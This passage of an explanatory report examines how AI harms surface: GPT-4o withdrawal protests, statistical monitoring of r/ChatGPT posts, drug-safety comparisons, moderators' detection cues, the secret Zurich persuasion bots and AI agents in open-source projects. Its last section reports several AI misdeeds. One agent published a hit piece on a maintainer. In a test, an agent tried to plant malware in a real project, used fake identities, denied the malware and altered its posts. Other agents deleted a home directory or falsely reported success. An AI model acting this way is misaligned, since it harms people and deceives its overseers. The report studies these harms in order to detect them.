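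The complaints were about the model's performance as well as users' feelings. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) gives examples from the same month. A Japanese user had cried all morning over losing something "like a friend of my heart", and an English-speaking user said the new model struggled with reasoning and contradicted itself.

These posts are good evidence of what their writers wanted but poor evidence of what ChatGPT's users wanted in general, because Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts and people who preferred GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag. Wu collected a much larger set, 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, but the accounts averaged about ten posts each and belonged to people who had chosen to campaign.

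The protesters' belief that GPT-5 lacked empathy is also open to question. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran 14 scripted emotional conversations five times each with three OpenAI models, and an automated system scored the answers from 1 to 10. GPT-4o averaged 8.73 for empathy and GPT-5-mini, a small model from the newer generation, averaged 8.83, which is not a meaningful difference. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis. In a conversation with a minor who disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for this in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. GPT-4o was more careful about giving advice, scoring two points higher than GPT-5-mini on that measure in a conversation about panic attacks.

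GPT-4o's fans may thus have been right that something had changed, even if empathy was the wrong name for it. The study cannot rule out a real loss. It used new ten-message conversations, and a person who has talked to the same model every night for months may feel the loss of habits and phrases that such a test would never bring out. It also tested GPT-5-mini, not the full GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o in August.

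The protests are also evidence of harm, but mainly of the kind Rowe and colleagues counted, which the withdrawal itself caused. Besides the distress, some people lost working methods they had built up over months. Some of this harm may have come from the way OpenAI acted. Lai found that 28% of posts mentioning a loss of choice also mentioned users' rights, compared with 15% of other posts. Lai found no clear difference of this kind for expressions of grief. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to".

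More notice might have prevented some of the anger, but the two weeks OpenAI gave in 2026 did not. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users, so that could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. Altman had earlier promised "plenty of notice", according to Briefly's *OpenAI axes ChatGPT models with just two weeks' warning*. Wu found that posting peaked around the retirement, although by then the campaign was also better organised than in August.

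None of this shows that GPT-4o was safe to keep. A user who told OpenAI that the model had "saved me from anxiety and depression" may have been describing a real benefit, a growing dependence, or both, and it is impossible to tell which from a post. The campaign to save GPT-4o was unlikely to include people it had harmed, and could not include those who had died. OpenAI treated strong attachment as a warning sign and estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed potentially heightened levels of it. In Wu's analysis, the most common reason for keeping GPT-4o was trust and an ongoing relationship with it, which appeared in 37% of the posts that gave a reason.

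Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model. Wu has so far published checks of the sorting only for users' reasons, on a sample of 200 posts, so the numbers are approximate. They still show that campaigners wanted more than the model's return. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 46% asked OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and 42% asked it to restore or keep GPT-4o. About 13% objected to portrayals of GPT-4o's users as addicted or deluded, or of their campaign as spam.

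Another 21% demanded an end to changes in how the model behaved. One such change became public in September 2025, when OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to a different model partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. Protesters considered this a fault, although OpenAI described it as a safety improvement. The switching may have protected some people while needlessly interrupting others.

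OpenAI also had a business reason to satisfy the protesters. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily use by 5% by the end of the year. The company gave customers a choice of personalities, and later said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Many of the protesters were paying customers who might cancel, whereas the relatives who had written on Reddit in the spring wanted someone to use ChatGPT less.

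## How early statistical monitoring of forums can detect a harm

People noticed the flattery of April 2025 by comparing screenshots, and Adele Lopez dated the surge in "awakened" chatbots by reading hundreds of accounts. Slow changes are harder to notice this way. A regular reader of r/ChatGPT might not realise that posts about using the chatbot as a therapist had risen from about one in 140 to one in 33 over three years. A program that sorts and counts every post could detect such a change, possibly long before anyone complained. Two studies from 2026 tried this with AI harms. An older European project had already tested the same idea much more strictly on the side effects of medicines.

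### Three years of posts on r/ChatGPT

The subreddit r/ChatGPT opened on 1 December 2022, the day after ChatGPT's launch. Jessica Dai, who led the proposal for aggregated individual reporting, also led *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, a study of the subreddit's posts up to the end of November 2025. Dai and colleagues excluded very short posts, posts with fewer than two comments, and deleted or removed posts, which left 137,154 posts, with a median of 107 a day. These came from 89,346 accounts, most of which posted only once, so a few enthusiasts are unlikely to have produced the trends.

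The researchers did not decide in advance which topics to look for. They extracted them in four steps:

1. A language model converted each post into a long list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings had similar numbers.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a type of small neural network, learned 128 recurring patterns in those numbers and described each post using no more than four of them. Posts with more votes and comments had more influence on the patterns.
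3. Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, gave each pattern a name, such as "using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy".
4. The researchers dropped 42 patterns that were too general, too rare, or about images and product releases. For each of the other 86, GPT-4.1 mini judged three times whether a post fitted the topic, and the majority answer counted.

They then calculated each topic's share of the day's posts and smoothed it over 30 days. To find when each trend shifted, they fitted a line whose slope could change only on the dates of twelve major OpenAI releases. They repeated this on 100 random resamples of the posts and kept a slope change if it appeared in at least half of them.

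Posts about therapy rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both began rising faster on 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. Mostly different people posted about the two topics, and only 364 posts fitted both, out of 2,253 about therapy and 2,926 about companionship. Posts about whether the chatbot was conscious began to rise with the release of a new voice mode on 30 July.

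The rise may not have begun exactly when GPT-4o was released. The method allowed the trend to change only on release dates, and the nearest alternatives were in January and July 2024, so it would probably have dated any rise that began that spring to GPT-4o's release. OpenAI had also given ChatGPT a memory of past conversations in April. Dai and colleagues therefore do not formally claim that GPT-4o caused the increase.

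A topic's share of posts also differs from its share of use. Posts about programming fell from 5.0% to 1.6%, although people kept using ChatGPT to write code. The researchers suggest that such uses became too ordinary to post about, or that the discussion moved to specialised forums. Using a chatbot as a therapist may simply have seemed worth posting about for longer. The increase in therapy posts was a reason to investigate, but it did not by itself establish harm. One in five of them described how ChatGPT had helped the writer, compared with 1.8% of all posts.

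The study also covers the week after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, when 1,332 posts complained about the new model, the loss of the old one or missing conversations. At least 406 of them (30.5%) involved emotional engagement with the chatbot. A month later, OpenAI's economics team reported that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about companionship or social and emotional issues. Dai and colleagues see the gap as evidence that counting messages understates how much this use affects people.

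The 1.9% is a share of ChatGPT messages, while the 30.5% is a share of complaints. Someone who confides in ChatGPT every night may also ask it for recipes and spreadsheet help all day, so the emotional share of their messages may be small even if they depend on it. The complaints came from people upset enough to post in the week their companion disappeared. The 30.5% also depends on a broad definition. Only 164 of the complaints, or 12%, carried the therapy or companionship label, though that is still well above 1.9%. The researchers found the other 242 by sorting the complaints more finely, which brought in, for example, posts that mourned a lost conversation.

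### How PuLSE decides that a topic has grown

It is much easier to find a trend when looking back over three years than while it is happening. Dai and colleagues therefore designed a method for monitoring posts as they arrive, called PuLSE (Public and Longitudinal Signals for Evaluation). It works as follows:

1. **Set a baseline.** The program learns 64 topics from an initial set of posts, in this case the first 16 weeks of the subreddit, and records how accurately those topics describe the posts.
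2. **Keep the topics up to date.** Each day it checks whether the error on new posts is more than 1.05 times the baseline error. Once there is strong enough evidence of this, it learns a fresh set of topics from everything posted so far. This happened in September 2023, April 2024 and April 2025.
3. **Choose what to watch.** A person selects one or more topics, and the program records how common each has been up to that day.
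4. **State a null hypothesis.** This is the assumption that nothing important has changed, meaning that the topic is no more than 1.05 times as common as before. The 5% tolerance prevents alerts about trivial growth.
5. **Test it every day.** The program raises an alert when the evidence against the null hypothesis is strong enough.
6. **Decide what to do.** A person can investigate, ignore the alert or restart the test. It is also possible to restart all the tests when a developer releases a new model.

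In step 5, PuLSE uses a test that remains valid whenever the researcher stops testing. An ordinary significance test is valid only if the researcher fixes the amount of data in advance. A researcher who ran one every day and stopped at the first significant result would eventually find one by chance.

The test works like a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis, starting with one dollar. Suppose that μ is the highest average the null hypothesis allows for a topic and x is the topic's actual share of posts that day. The day's result multiplies the gambler's money by

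1 + λ(x − μ)

where λ, a number from 0 to 1, is the size of the bet. The gambler can use only the results of earlier days to choose λ. If the null hypothesis is true, x will on average be no higher than μ, so the gambler can't expect to make money. A theorem called Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of ever turning one dollar into ten is at most one in ten, however long the betting goes on. PuLSE has an error rate of 0.1, so it raises an alert at ten dollars.

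Watching several topics makes a false alert more likely, so the program divides the error rate among them. With three topics, each has an error rate of about 0.033 and must reach 30 dollars to trigger an alert. With all 64, each must reach 640 dollars.

### The alert of October 2024

Dai and colleagues ran the method on the old posts in date order, as if it had been monitoring the forum at the time. These are the dates on which it would have raised alerts. The tests for therapy and spirituality began on the day of GPT-4o's release, and the others began in September 2023.

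| Topic | Watching 1 topic | Watching 3 topics | Watching 64 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance on AI as therapist or confidant | 20 Oct 2024 | 29 Oct 2024 | 16 Dec 2024 |
| Gratitude toward ChatGPT | 25 Oct 2024 | 12 Nov 2024 | 5 Jan 2025 |
| Medical and psychological advice | 19 Dec 2024 | 19 Feb 2025 | 30 May 2025 |
| AI consciousness and sentience | 1 Feb 2025 | 27 Feb 2025 | 7 May 2025 |
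| Spirituality and metaphysics | 5 Mar 2025 | 4 Apr 2025 | 28 May 2025 |

The researchers date the first therapy alert to 29 October 2024, six months before the rollback of the flattering update and nine months before OpenAI's August 2025 statement on delusion and emotional dependency. Nine months is an impressive lead time, but some people were already aware of the issue. OpenAI had included a short section on emotional reliance in its August 2024 safety document for GPT-4o, and newspapers were running personal stories about chatbots as therapists in the same week as the alert. Altman later claimed that, by August 2025, OpenAI had been following such use for about a year. The alert would have added evidence that the use was growing, which anecdotes and a general warning could not provide.

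The earliest set of topics, from March 2023, included one about using ChatGPT as a therapist, but it would have raised no alert, even when the test was applied to that topic alone. Dai and colleagues think the program's description of the topic was too weak, or did not fit the way people wrote about it later. The September 2023 set had only a broader topic, medical and psychological advice, which gave a later alert. The successful topic first appeared in the set from April 2024, the month before GPT-4o came out. A monitor can't rely on such lucky timing, which suggests that a new harm might go uncounted for months if the program has no suitable topic for it.

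Hindsight also weakens the result, because the researchers selected the therapy topic by hand when they already knew that emotional reliance had become a serious concern. The fairest answer to this objection is the alert date from monitoring all 64 topics, which requires no foresight. That alert comes in mid-December, only seven weeks after the one in October.

A statistical correction can't identify which alerts deserve attention, however. Gratitude toward ChatGPT would have set off an alert at almost the same time as therapy, and the alert would have been correct because the topic had grown. But few people in the autumn of 2024 would have seen a rise in gratitude as a problem. The published dates cover only these five topics, so it is unclear how many other alerts a monitor would have had to look into.

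Therapy is also a different subject from AI-associated delusions. The closest topics, consciousness and spirituality, gave alerts much later. A monitor tracking three topics would have given these alerts one or two months before the *Rolling Stone* report of 4 May 2025, and one tracking all 64 would have given them slightly after it. Both would still have preceded OpenAI's August statement by at least two months. Starting the consciousness test in March 2024 instead moves its alert dates forward by three to five weeks.

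### How long a doubling takes to stand out

A gradual trend takes time to detect, partly because small numbers vary by chance. The following example isolates the effect of chance. The doubling is hypothetical, but the number of posts, the tolerance and the error rate come from the r/ChatGPT study.

Suppose a topic's share of 107 daily posts jumps from 1% to 2%. The expected number of posts on the topic rises from about one a day to about two, or from 7.5 to 15 a week. At the old rate, a week with 15 or more such posts would occur about once in 100 weeks, so a single one looks convincing. But someone who checked every week for a year would have roughly a 40% chance of seeing at least one even if nothing had changed.

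The betting test avoids this problem. In the best case, the gambler bets on each post separately, starts on the day of the jump and correctly guesses its size. With the 5% tolerance, the null hypothesis allows the topic to make up 1.05% of posts. Each post on the topic then multiplies the gambler's money by 0.02/0.0105, or about 1.905, and each other post multiplies it by 0.98/0.9895, or about 0.9904. At the new rate, an average day has 2.14 posts on the topic and 104.86 others, so the day's multiplier is typically

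1.905^2.14 × 0.9904^104.86 ≈ 1.44

At 44% growth a day, the gambler's money passes ten dollars on the seventh day, which would trigger an alert if this were the only topic. With three topics, the alert would come on the tenth day, and with 64, on the eighteenth. The topic gets only about two posts a day, so chance could easily move these dates by several days.

A real monitor would be slower because it doesn't know the size of the change. A gambler who had placed the same bets before the jump would also have lost more than a quarter of their money on a typical day, and would have to win it back. Restarting the test when a new model comes out helps with this.

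The formal version of PuLSE would be even slower for such a rare topic, because it bets on each day's average and limits λ to 1. After the doubling, x − μ is only 0.0095, so the money grows by less than 1% a day and takes at least eight months to reach ten dollars. The actual therapy alert came sooner, perhaps because the test counted every post that registered on the topic at all, which is a looser standard than the yes-or-no labels. A similar monitor for rare harms would work better if it bet on each post instead of on each day's average.

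Detection is also slower on smaller forums. With five posts a day, the same doubling would take over four months to detect even with the best bets, and a moderator who reads every post would probably notice it first.

### Sorting 5.7 million posts by type of harm

PuLSE looks for growth in any topic, whereas the October 2026 study by Rowe and colleagues started with harms. They took posts from the 1,000 subreddits that had the highest proportions of posts about AI harms in a test sample. A first filter kept about 575,000 posts, and a language model picked out short phrases for the problems described in each, such as "API token leaks". The model merged similar phrases until about 43,000 remained. It then arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories and assigned every post to one or more of them. The computing cost about $3,500 in total.

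The filter's test used 100 posts, 50 that the filter had kept and 50 that it had rejected. Of the kept posts, 70% described an AI harm (a precision of 0.70), and the filter found 97% of the harm posts in the test (a recall of 0.97). These figures imply that 35 of the kept posts and one of the rejected posts described a harm.

In the full collection, however, the filter rejected about nine posts for every one it kept. If one in 50 of those rejected posts described a harm, the filter missed around 100,000 harm posts and found around 400,000, which gives a recall of about 0.80. This estimate rests on a single post, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. Missing a fifth of the posts would hardly affect a count of a common complaint, but it could matter for a harm that only a few people have described.

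Two researchers checked 129 category labels that the later sorting had assigned to 60 posts. They judged 89% of the labels correct, although they had agreed with each other only 72% of the time before discussing their differences. User frustration was by far the largest category, applying to 45% of posts and including many routine complaints. Hallucinations and other inaccuracies applied to 16%, and psychological distress to 14%.

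The monitoring detected sudden events fastest. The number of posts expressing grief over a discontinued AI companion jumped in August 2025 and February 2026, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, with smaller jumps after changes at the companion service Character.AI. Rowe and colleagues write that the effects appeared in the data within days. That is faster than an incident database or an expert review, but it gave no warning in these cases, since OpenAI knew what it had withdrawn and protesters were already telling it how they felt.

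Fast detection is more useful when the developer doesn't know about the problem. Posts about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's computer or accounts, rose steeply in early 2026. One person reported that an agent had deleted their entire home directory while they were away. Another described an agent that tried to fix an error by running a malicious command in the error message, which let a hacker into the computer. People can often recognise harms like these and say when they happened, which is harder with a delusion that grows over weeks. But some posts described agents that reported success when they had failed, so users might still find out late.

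The team also had the benefit of hindsight, because it created the categories from all 18 months of posts. Ranking phrases by frequency is particularly unsuited to early warning, since a new harm starts with only a few posts and might not make the list. At this price a monitor could rebuild the categories every month, but someone would still need to look through the rare phrases.

To find out what else was missing, the team compared its categories with the 24 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue based largely on expert work. The Reddit categories fully covered 13, partly covered eight and missed three, which were concentration of power, environmental harm, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. They included cyberattacks but not weapons development. Reddit users discussed these missing subjects too rarely to produce a category. Over 70% of the posts were about harm to the writer,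 and few people can trace a change in their own lives to the concentration of power in AI companies. Forum monitoring will tend to miss such risks, as well as harms to people who don't post, however well the software works.

### The stricter test with medicines

Drug regulators face a similar problem. Clinical trials can miss rare side effects, so regulators collect reports from doctors and patients once a medicine is on sale. WEB-RADR, a European project that ran from 2014 to 2017, investigated whether social media could reveal side effects sooner. Unlike the AI studies, it could compare social media with an established reporting system and a long list of cases where the answer was already known.

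Caster, Dietrich and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection*, studied 75 drugs. They used two sets of side effects that experts had already accepted as genuine concerns, with a date for each side effect. One set contained 200 safety signals from the project's partners, and the other 62 changes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had made to drug labels. The researchers collected millions of Twitter and Facebook posts about the drugs from March 2012 to March 2015 and used software to extract the names of drugs and symptoms. For comparison, they took reports from the same period in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's international database of suspected side effects.

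They then applied standard algorithms to both sources. Most of these check whether a drug and a symptom appear together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. The researchers scored the algorithms by the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well an algorithm ranks real side effects above other drug-symptom pairs. A perfect algorithm scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

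| Result | Twitter and Facebook | VigiBase |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the 200 safety signals | 0.47–0.53 | 0.64–0.69 |
| Score on the 62 label changes | 0.48–0.53 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Safety signals found before their official date, at best | 31 (16%) | 66 (33%) |
| Label changes found before their official date, at best | 4 (6%) | 17 (27%) |

Social media did no better than guessing. VigiBase was far from perfect, but it found at least twice as many of the side effects early as social media did. Caster and colleagues concluded that this kind of broad search of social media "performs poorly" and should not take resources from other drug-safety work.

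WEB-RADR's *IMI1 Final Project Report* does, however, list "skin discomfort", "drug tolerance" and "elevated mood" as areas where social media might help. People can notice these in themselves and describe them without a doctor. The same is true of attachment to a chatbot, which may be one reason it was so visible on Reddit.

The best objection to the negative result is that the software found symptoms mainly by matching words against a list, so it could easily miss side effects described in slang. *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a review of 60 studies, calls this method extremely basic even for its time and argues that it severely undermines the conclusion. The language models in the two AI studies are much better at interpreting informal writing.

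However, better software can't recover information that people never post. *Can social media data lead to earlier detection of drug-related adverse events?* (Duh, Cremieux and colleagues, 2016) compared reviews on a patient website with reports to the FDA about atorvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. On the website, 2.5% of muscle pain cases were serious, compared with 38.2% in the FDA's database. The reviewers were also ten years younger on average. Official databases have gaps too. *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums* cites an estimate that between 78% and 99% of side effects in France went unreported from 1997 to 2002. It recommends using forums as a secondary source, to reinforce signals from official reports or to follow new ones.

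WEB-RADR is stronger evidence about monitoring in general than the r/ChatGPT study, because it tested hundreds of known side effects, including many that social media had missed, while Dai and colleagues tested a trend they already knew was there. But AI has no equivalent of VigiBase. The AI Incident Database, to which anyone can submit cases, holds just over 1,600 reports, according to Rowe and colleagues. Forums could therefore add a good deal to what is known about AI harms, even though social media added little to VigiBase's millions of medical reports. Members of r/ChatGPT also write about one product at length, whereas a tweet may mention a drug only in passing.

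A comparable test for AI would need a dated list of harms, including some first revealed by courts, journalists or developers' own records, and changes that turned out to be harmless. Someone would also have to choose the topics before knowing which ones involved harm. Dai and colleagues now update their analysis daily with live posts on a public website, so they could begin such a test by recording in advance which topics they are watching.

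## What moderators and maintainers can recognise, and what deceives them

Counting posts doesn't show whether sincere people wrote them. Moderators try to judge sincerity one suspicious post at a time, and software maintainers face a similar problem when a stranger offers them code. Most of the evidence about their judgement concerns AI-written text and AI-run accounts. Recognising these is a different skill from recognising that a chatbot has harmed someone, but it is easier to study, because whoever produced the post or ran the account knows whether AI was involved.

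### The cues that Reddit moderators rely on

The fifteen moderators whom Lloyd and colleagues interviewed in 2023 ran more than 100 subreddits between them, including some of the largest on the site. They described four kinds of cue:

- Twelve of them looked for patterns in the wording, such as stock phrases or an argument that keeps repeating itself.
- Six looked at the account behind the post. They were suspicious if someone's writing suddenly changed, or if the account's age and history resembled those of ordinary spam accounts.
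- Four compared the post with the habits of their own forum. Regulars on r/AskHistorians answer questions in a recognisable way, and a moderator there said that AI answers felt too formal.
- Four used their knowledge of the subject. A moderator of r/museum, a forum about art, would be wary of a 16th-century French academic painter nobody had heard of.

Lloyd and colleagues left out the exact giveaways because they didn't want to help people avoid them. The last two kinds of cue depend on knowledge that an AI developer's staff are unlikely to have, which is a good reason to value moderators' judgement.

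Using these cues takes time because a moderator has to read a long answer to the end before deciding, while anyone can produce one with AI in seconds. Moderators were afraid of accusing the wrong person. One from r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask for simple explanations, said the team might watch an account for a while before banning it. A moderator of r/changemyview didn't trust detection software by itself and said, "We always try to talk to the user". Seven of the fifteen relied partly on members to point out suspicious posts, although this can lead members to accuse one another.

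Most of the moderators were confident that their methods worked, but nobody had tested them. Moderators may learn about a wrongful ban because the banned person can complain, but they get no such feedback about AI posts that pass as human, so they could miss many and remain just as confident. Newer models also probably produce less repetitive prose and fewer invented facts than models did in 2023, which would make two of the four cues less useful.

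### How often people and software are right

Lloyd and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Clark and colleagues as evidence that people can't reliably tell AI-written text from human writing. A moderator who has read thousands of posts in one forum may do better than the average reader, so the experiment doesn't establish how well moderators can tell the two apart.

A more recent test comes from the subreddit r/RealOrAI, although it covers pictures and videos. Members decide together whether an item is real or AI-generated. In some posts the submitter already knows the answer and sends it privately to a bot, which publishes it only after members have had 12 hours to comment. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, compared the members' collective verdict with the answer in 285 such posts. The verdict was right 72.3% of the time. Someone who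 called every item real would have been right 58% of the time, so the members had some skill.

Most of their mistakes were false accusations. They judged 55 of the 166 real items to be AI-generated, or one in three, and missed 24 of the 119 AI-generated ones, or one in five. Over the year, the odds that they would misjudge a real item rose by about 16% a month. They seemed to get better at catching AI-generated items at a similar rate, so their overall accuracy did not change significantly. Elmas attributes both trends to growing suspicion of all items, whether real or AI-generated.

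These figures have limits. Submitters chose the items, perhaps because they were hard, and researchers relied on them for the correct answers. Written posts may also be easier or harder to judge than pictures. But the study suggests how a group can do better than its individual members, since one person who finds the original photograph can settle the question for everyone. About 70% of the comments that gave reasons discussed how an item looked or sounded. Only 4% traced its origin, which is much better evidence. Origin came up 4.3 times as often in summaries of the members' arguments.

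Six of the moderators had pasted posts into AI-detection tools. One from r/WritingPrompts, a fiction-writing forum, tried a tool that flagged every poem as AI-written because poems are short. Accuracy also depends on which model produced the text. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) reports that one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, reliably recognised only GPT-4o's writing in Reddit comments. The researchers could still use it to look for differences between large groups in a collection of 223,775 comments, but a moderator who suspects one person does not know which model that person used, if any.

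Even an accurate detector would produce many false accusations in a forum where most people write their own comments. Suppose a forum receives 1,000 comments a day, 20 of them written by AI. A detector that catches 90% of the AI comments and wrongly flags 2% of the human ones will flag 18 AI comments and about 20 human ones. If a moderator bans everyone the detector flags, more than half of the people banned will be innocent.

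The mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. Lloyd and colleagues cite two relevant studies. Liang and colleagues found in 2023 that detectors were biased against non-native English writers, and Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman found in 2025 that people are more likely to suspect some social groups of using AI. The cues moderators use could have a similar effect. Someone who learned English from textbooks may write more formally than the regulars, and a newcomer has no posting history for moderators to check. Most of the moderators interviewed seemed unaware that their methods might be biased.

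Correctly identifying AI-generated text can also lead to an unfair decision. One r/AskHistorians moderator had no objection to an expert on German history who writes an answer in German and has ChatGPT translate it. A ban based only on the wording would exclude an expert the forum wants, even though the knowledge in the answer is their own.

### The r/changemyview experiment

Two of the moderators interviewed in 2023 came from the debating forum r/changemyview. Both had little concern about AI. One worried that it would make trolling easier but thought the team would cope, because "it's not that hard to tell when somebody's trolling on our subreddit". Little more than a year later, University of Zurich researchers began posting AI-written arguments on the forum through undisclosed AI accounts.

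*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a draft, describes the researchers' method. For each post they chose, language models wrote 16 possible replies, and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. An account posted the winner after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. Some replies drew on a model's guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their earlier posts. Others came from a model trained on comments that had changed someone's mind on r/changemyview, so that it would match the forum's style. A researcher checked every reply for harmful content before it appeared.

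The researchers started 34 accounts. Within two weeks, 21 of them were shadow-banned, according to Ho's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. The evidence suggests that Reddit, not the volunteer moderators, caught these accounts. The moderators attributed the removals to Reddit's admins in their announcement, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025). Reddit's chief legal officer said the company had been "able to detect many of these fake accounts", according to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded*. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of a 404 Media article, specifically credits automated spam filters.

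None of these sources mentions AI-written text as the reason for the bans. A spam filter may react to how new an account is or how often it posts. Reddit did not know that it had interrupted an experiment. Its chief legal officer said neither the company nor the moderators had known about the research beforehand, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

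The other 13 accounts continued for the rest of the experiment, which ran for four months until March 2025. They were still open on 26 April, when the moderators published their names. Counts of the comments range from 1,532 in the public dataset to 1,783 in The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, and the moderators put the figure at about 1,700. The researchers said the 13 accounts made 10 to 15 posts a day. This must be their combined total, because that rate gives about 1,200 to 1,800 posts over four months, which is consistent with the counts. Each account therefore posted about once a day, in a forum that received 7,000 posts daily.

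The moderators learned of all this only because the researchers messaged them on 17 March, after the experiment had ended. The researchers had planned this disclosure as part of the study, but someone with worse intentions would not have made one.

The moderators' cues did not help, for several reasons. Moderators can't spot a sudden change in someone's writing if AI has written everything the account ever posted. Training a model on successful comments from the forum makes its own comments stand out less from the usual style. Knowing the subject does little to expose an invented life story, and the accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Talking to the user works only once somebody has become suspicious.

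The researchers wrote that users "never raised concerns" that AI had written the comments, but this is only limited evidence that users had no suspicions. The forum's Rule 3 seems to have discouraged public accusations, since the moderators felt they had to explain that the rule did not stop members from discussing the accounts named in the announcement. Some members may have had doubts and kept quiet or reported them privately. But the announcement mentions no earlier suspicion, and any that existed did not stop the 13 accounts.

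The comments did have features in common, which *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) later identified by analysing the 1,532 released comments together. In 43% of them, the account claimed an identity or experience in the first person. Half of all the comments were between 200 and 256 words long. Compared with human arguments from the same forum, they contained more disagreement and relied more on outside sources than on personal experience. But Jaidka and Ahmed already knew which accounts to study, while a moderator looking at one 226-word comment about rail travel would have had no reason to open the other 1,531.

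The public disclosure may itself have done harm. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, asking whether people would now trust that they weren't talking to bots. If members become more suspicious without getting better at telling people from machines, they will probably make more false accusations, which is what Elmas observed.

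### AI agents in volunteer software projects

Software maintainers have an advantage over forum moderators because they can examine what a contribution does as well as how it reads. Anyone can propose a change to a public project on GitHub, a site where people share and develop code. AI agents can now find projects and submit proposals themselves. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reported that poor AI submissions were flooding the most popular projects, and that maintainers of smaller projects feared they would be next.

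In February 2026 an AI agent using the account crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a charting tool with about 130 million downloads a month. It was responding to a task marked as suitable for beginners. Willison (2026), in *12th February 2026*, thought the proposal was clearly AI-generated. The account's profile also had a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, which pointed to OpenClaw, software for running AI agents that uses similar imagery. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, closed the proposal, and the account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him.

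The post accused Shambaugh of gatekeeping and complained that he had rejected the code because he "decided that AI agents aren’t welcome contributors". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls the author an "alleged" AI agent and notes that people had been posing as agents on Moltbook, a social network built for them. Nobody had identified the agent's owner, according to the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). It was therefore easy to recognise the account's link to an AI agent, but much harder to tell how far a person had directed the attack. An investigator would need to know this to decide whether the model, its settings or its owner was at fault.

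Matplotlib already required a human to be involved in any new code and to show that they understood the changes, as Shambaugh wrote in a passage reproduced by jmason.ie's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). This made the project less dependent on spotting AI-written code. The requirement resembles the r/changemyview moderators' habit of talking to the user. It is fairer than judging someone's prose, because a person who used AI carefully can pass, but it helps less against an agent that can answer questions convincingly.

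An agent of that kind appeared in July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced models. AISI had asked several models to solve a hacking challenge in a simulated network. The models had access to the open internet, and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real public project. The agent created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, and when someone publicly challenged the proposal, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless.

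Reuters (2026) found that a bystander had raised the alarm before the human maintainer whom AISI credited with catching the code. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, was looking for projects to contribute to when he noticed that a proposed update to myNetwork, a network-scanning program, contained hidden malware. He posted a warning on the project's page. The agent denied that the update contained malware. A second account, in the name of a German engineer called Lena Brandt, agreed that the update was clean and urged the maintainer to accept it.

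The false agreement nearly worked. Demir said it made him "second-guess" whether he was accusing someone wrongly. He asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude to check his suspicions, and it supported him. The maintainer eventually rejected the update "for security reasons". Asking a chatbot was sensible, but a sycophantic one might have supported Demir even if he had been wrong. A better check is to run suspect code on an isolated machine and see what it does, and AISI reports that a member of the public did this.

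Demir recognised the attack, but he told Reuters that he thought he was dealing with a human "because it was clearly lying to me". He learned otherwise only when AISI contacted him. His warning was enough to protect myNetwork's users, since malicious code is dangerous whoever writes it. Anthropic or a regulator could not have learned from it that an Anthropic model was deceiving people, because nothing on the page connected the accounts to Mythos 5. AISI made that connection by reviewing its own records of the test.

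Luck also played a part. MyNetwork might have had no other careful reader that week, and Demir might have backed down when two accounts disagreed with him. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. This one catch is therefore weak evidence that volunteers would catch the next attempt, particularly in a small project with one busy maintainer.

### What makes a harm recognisable

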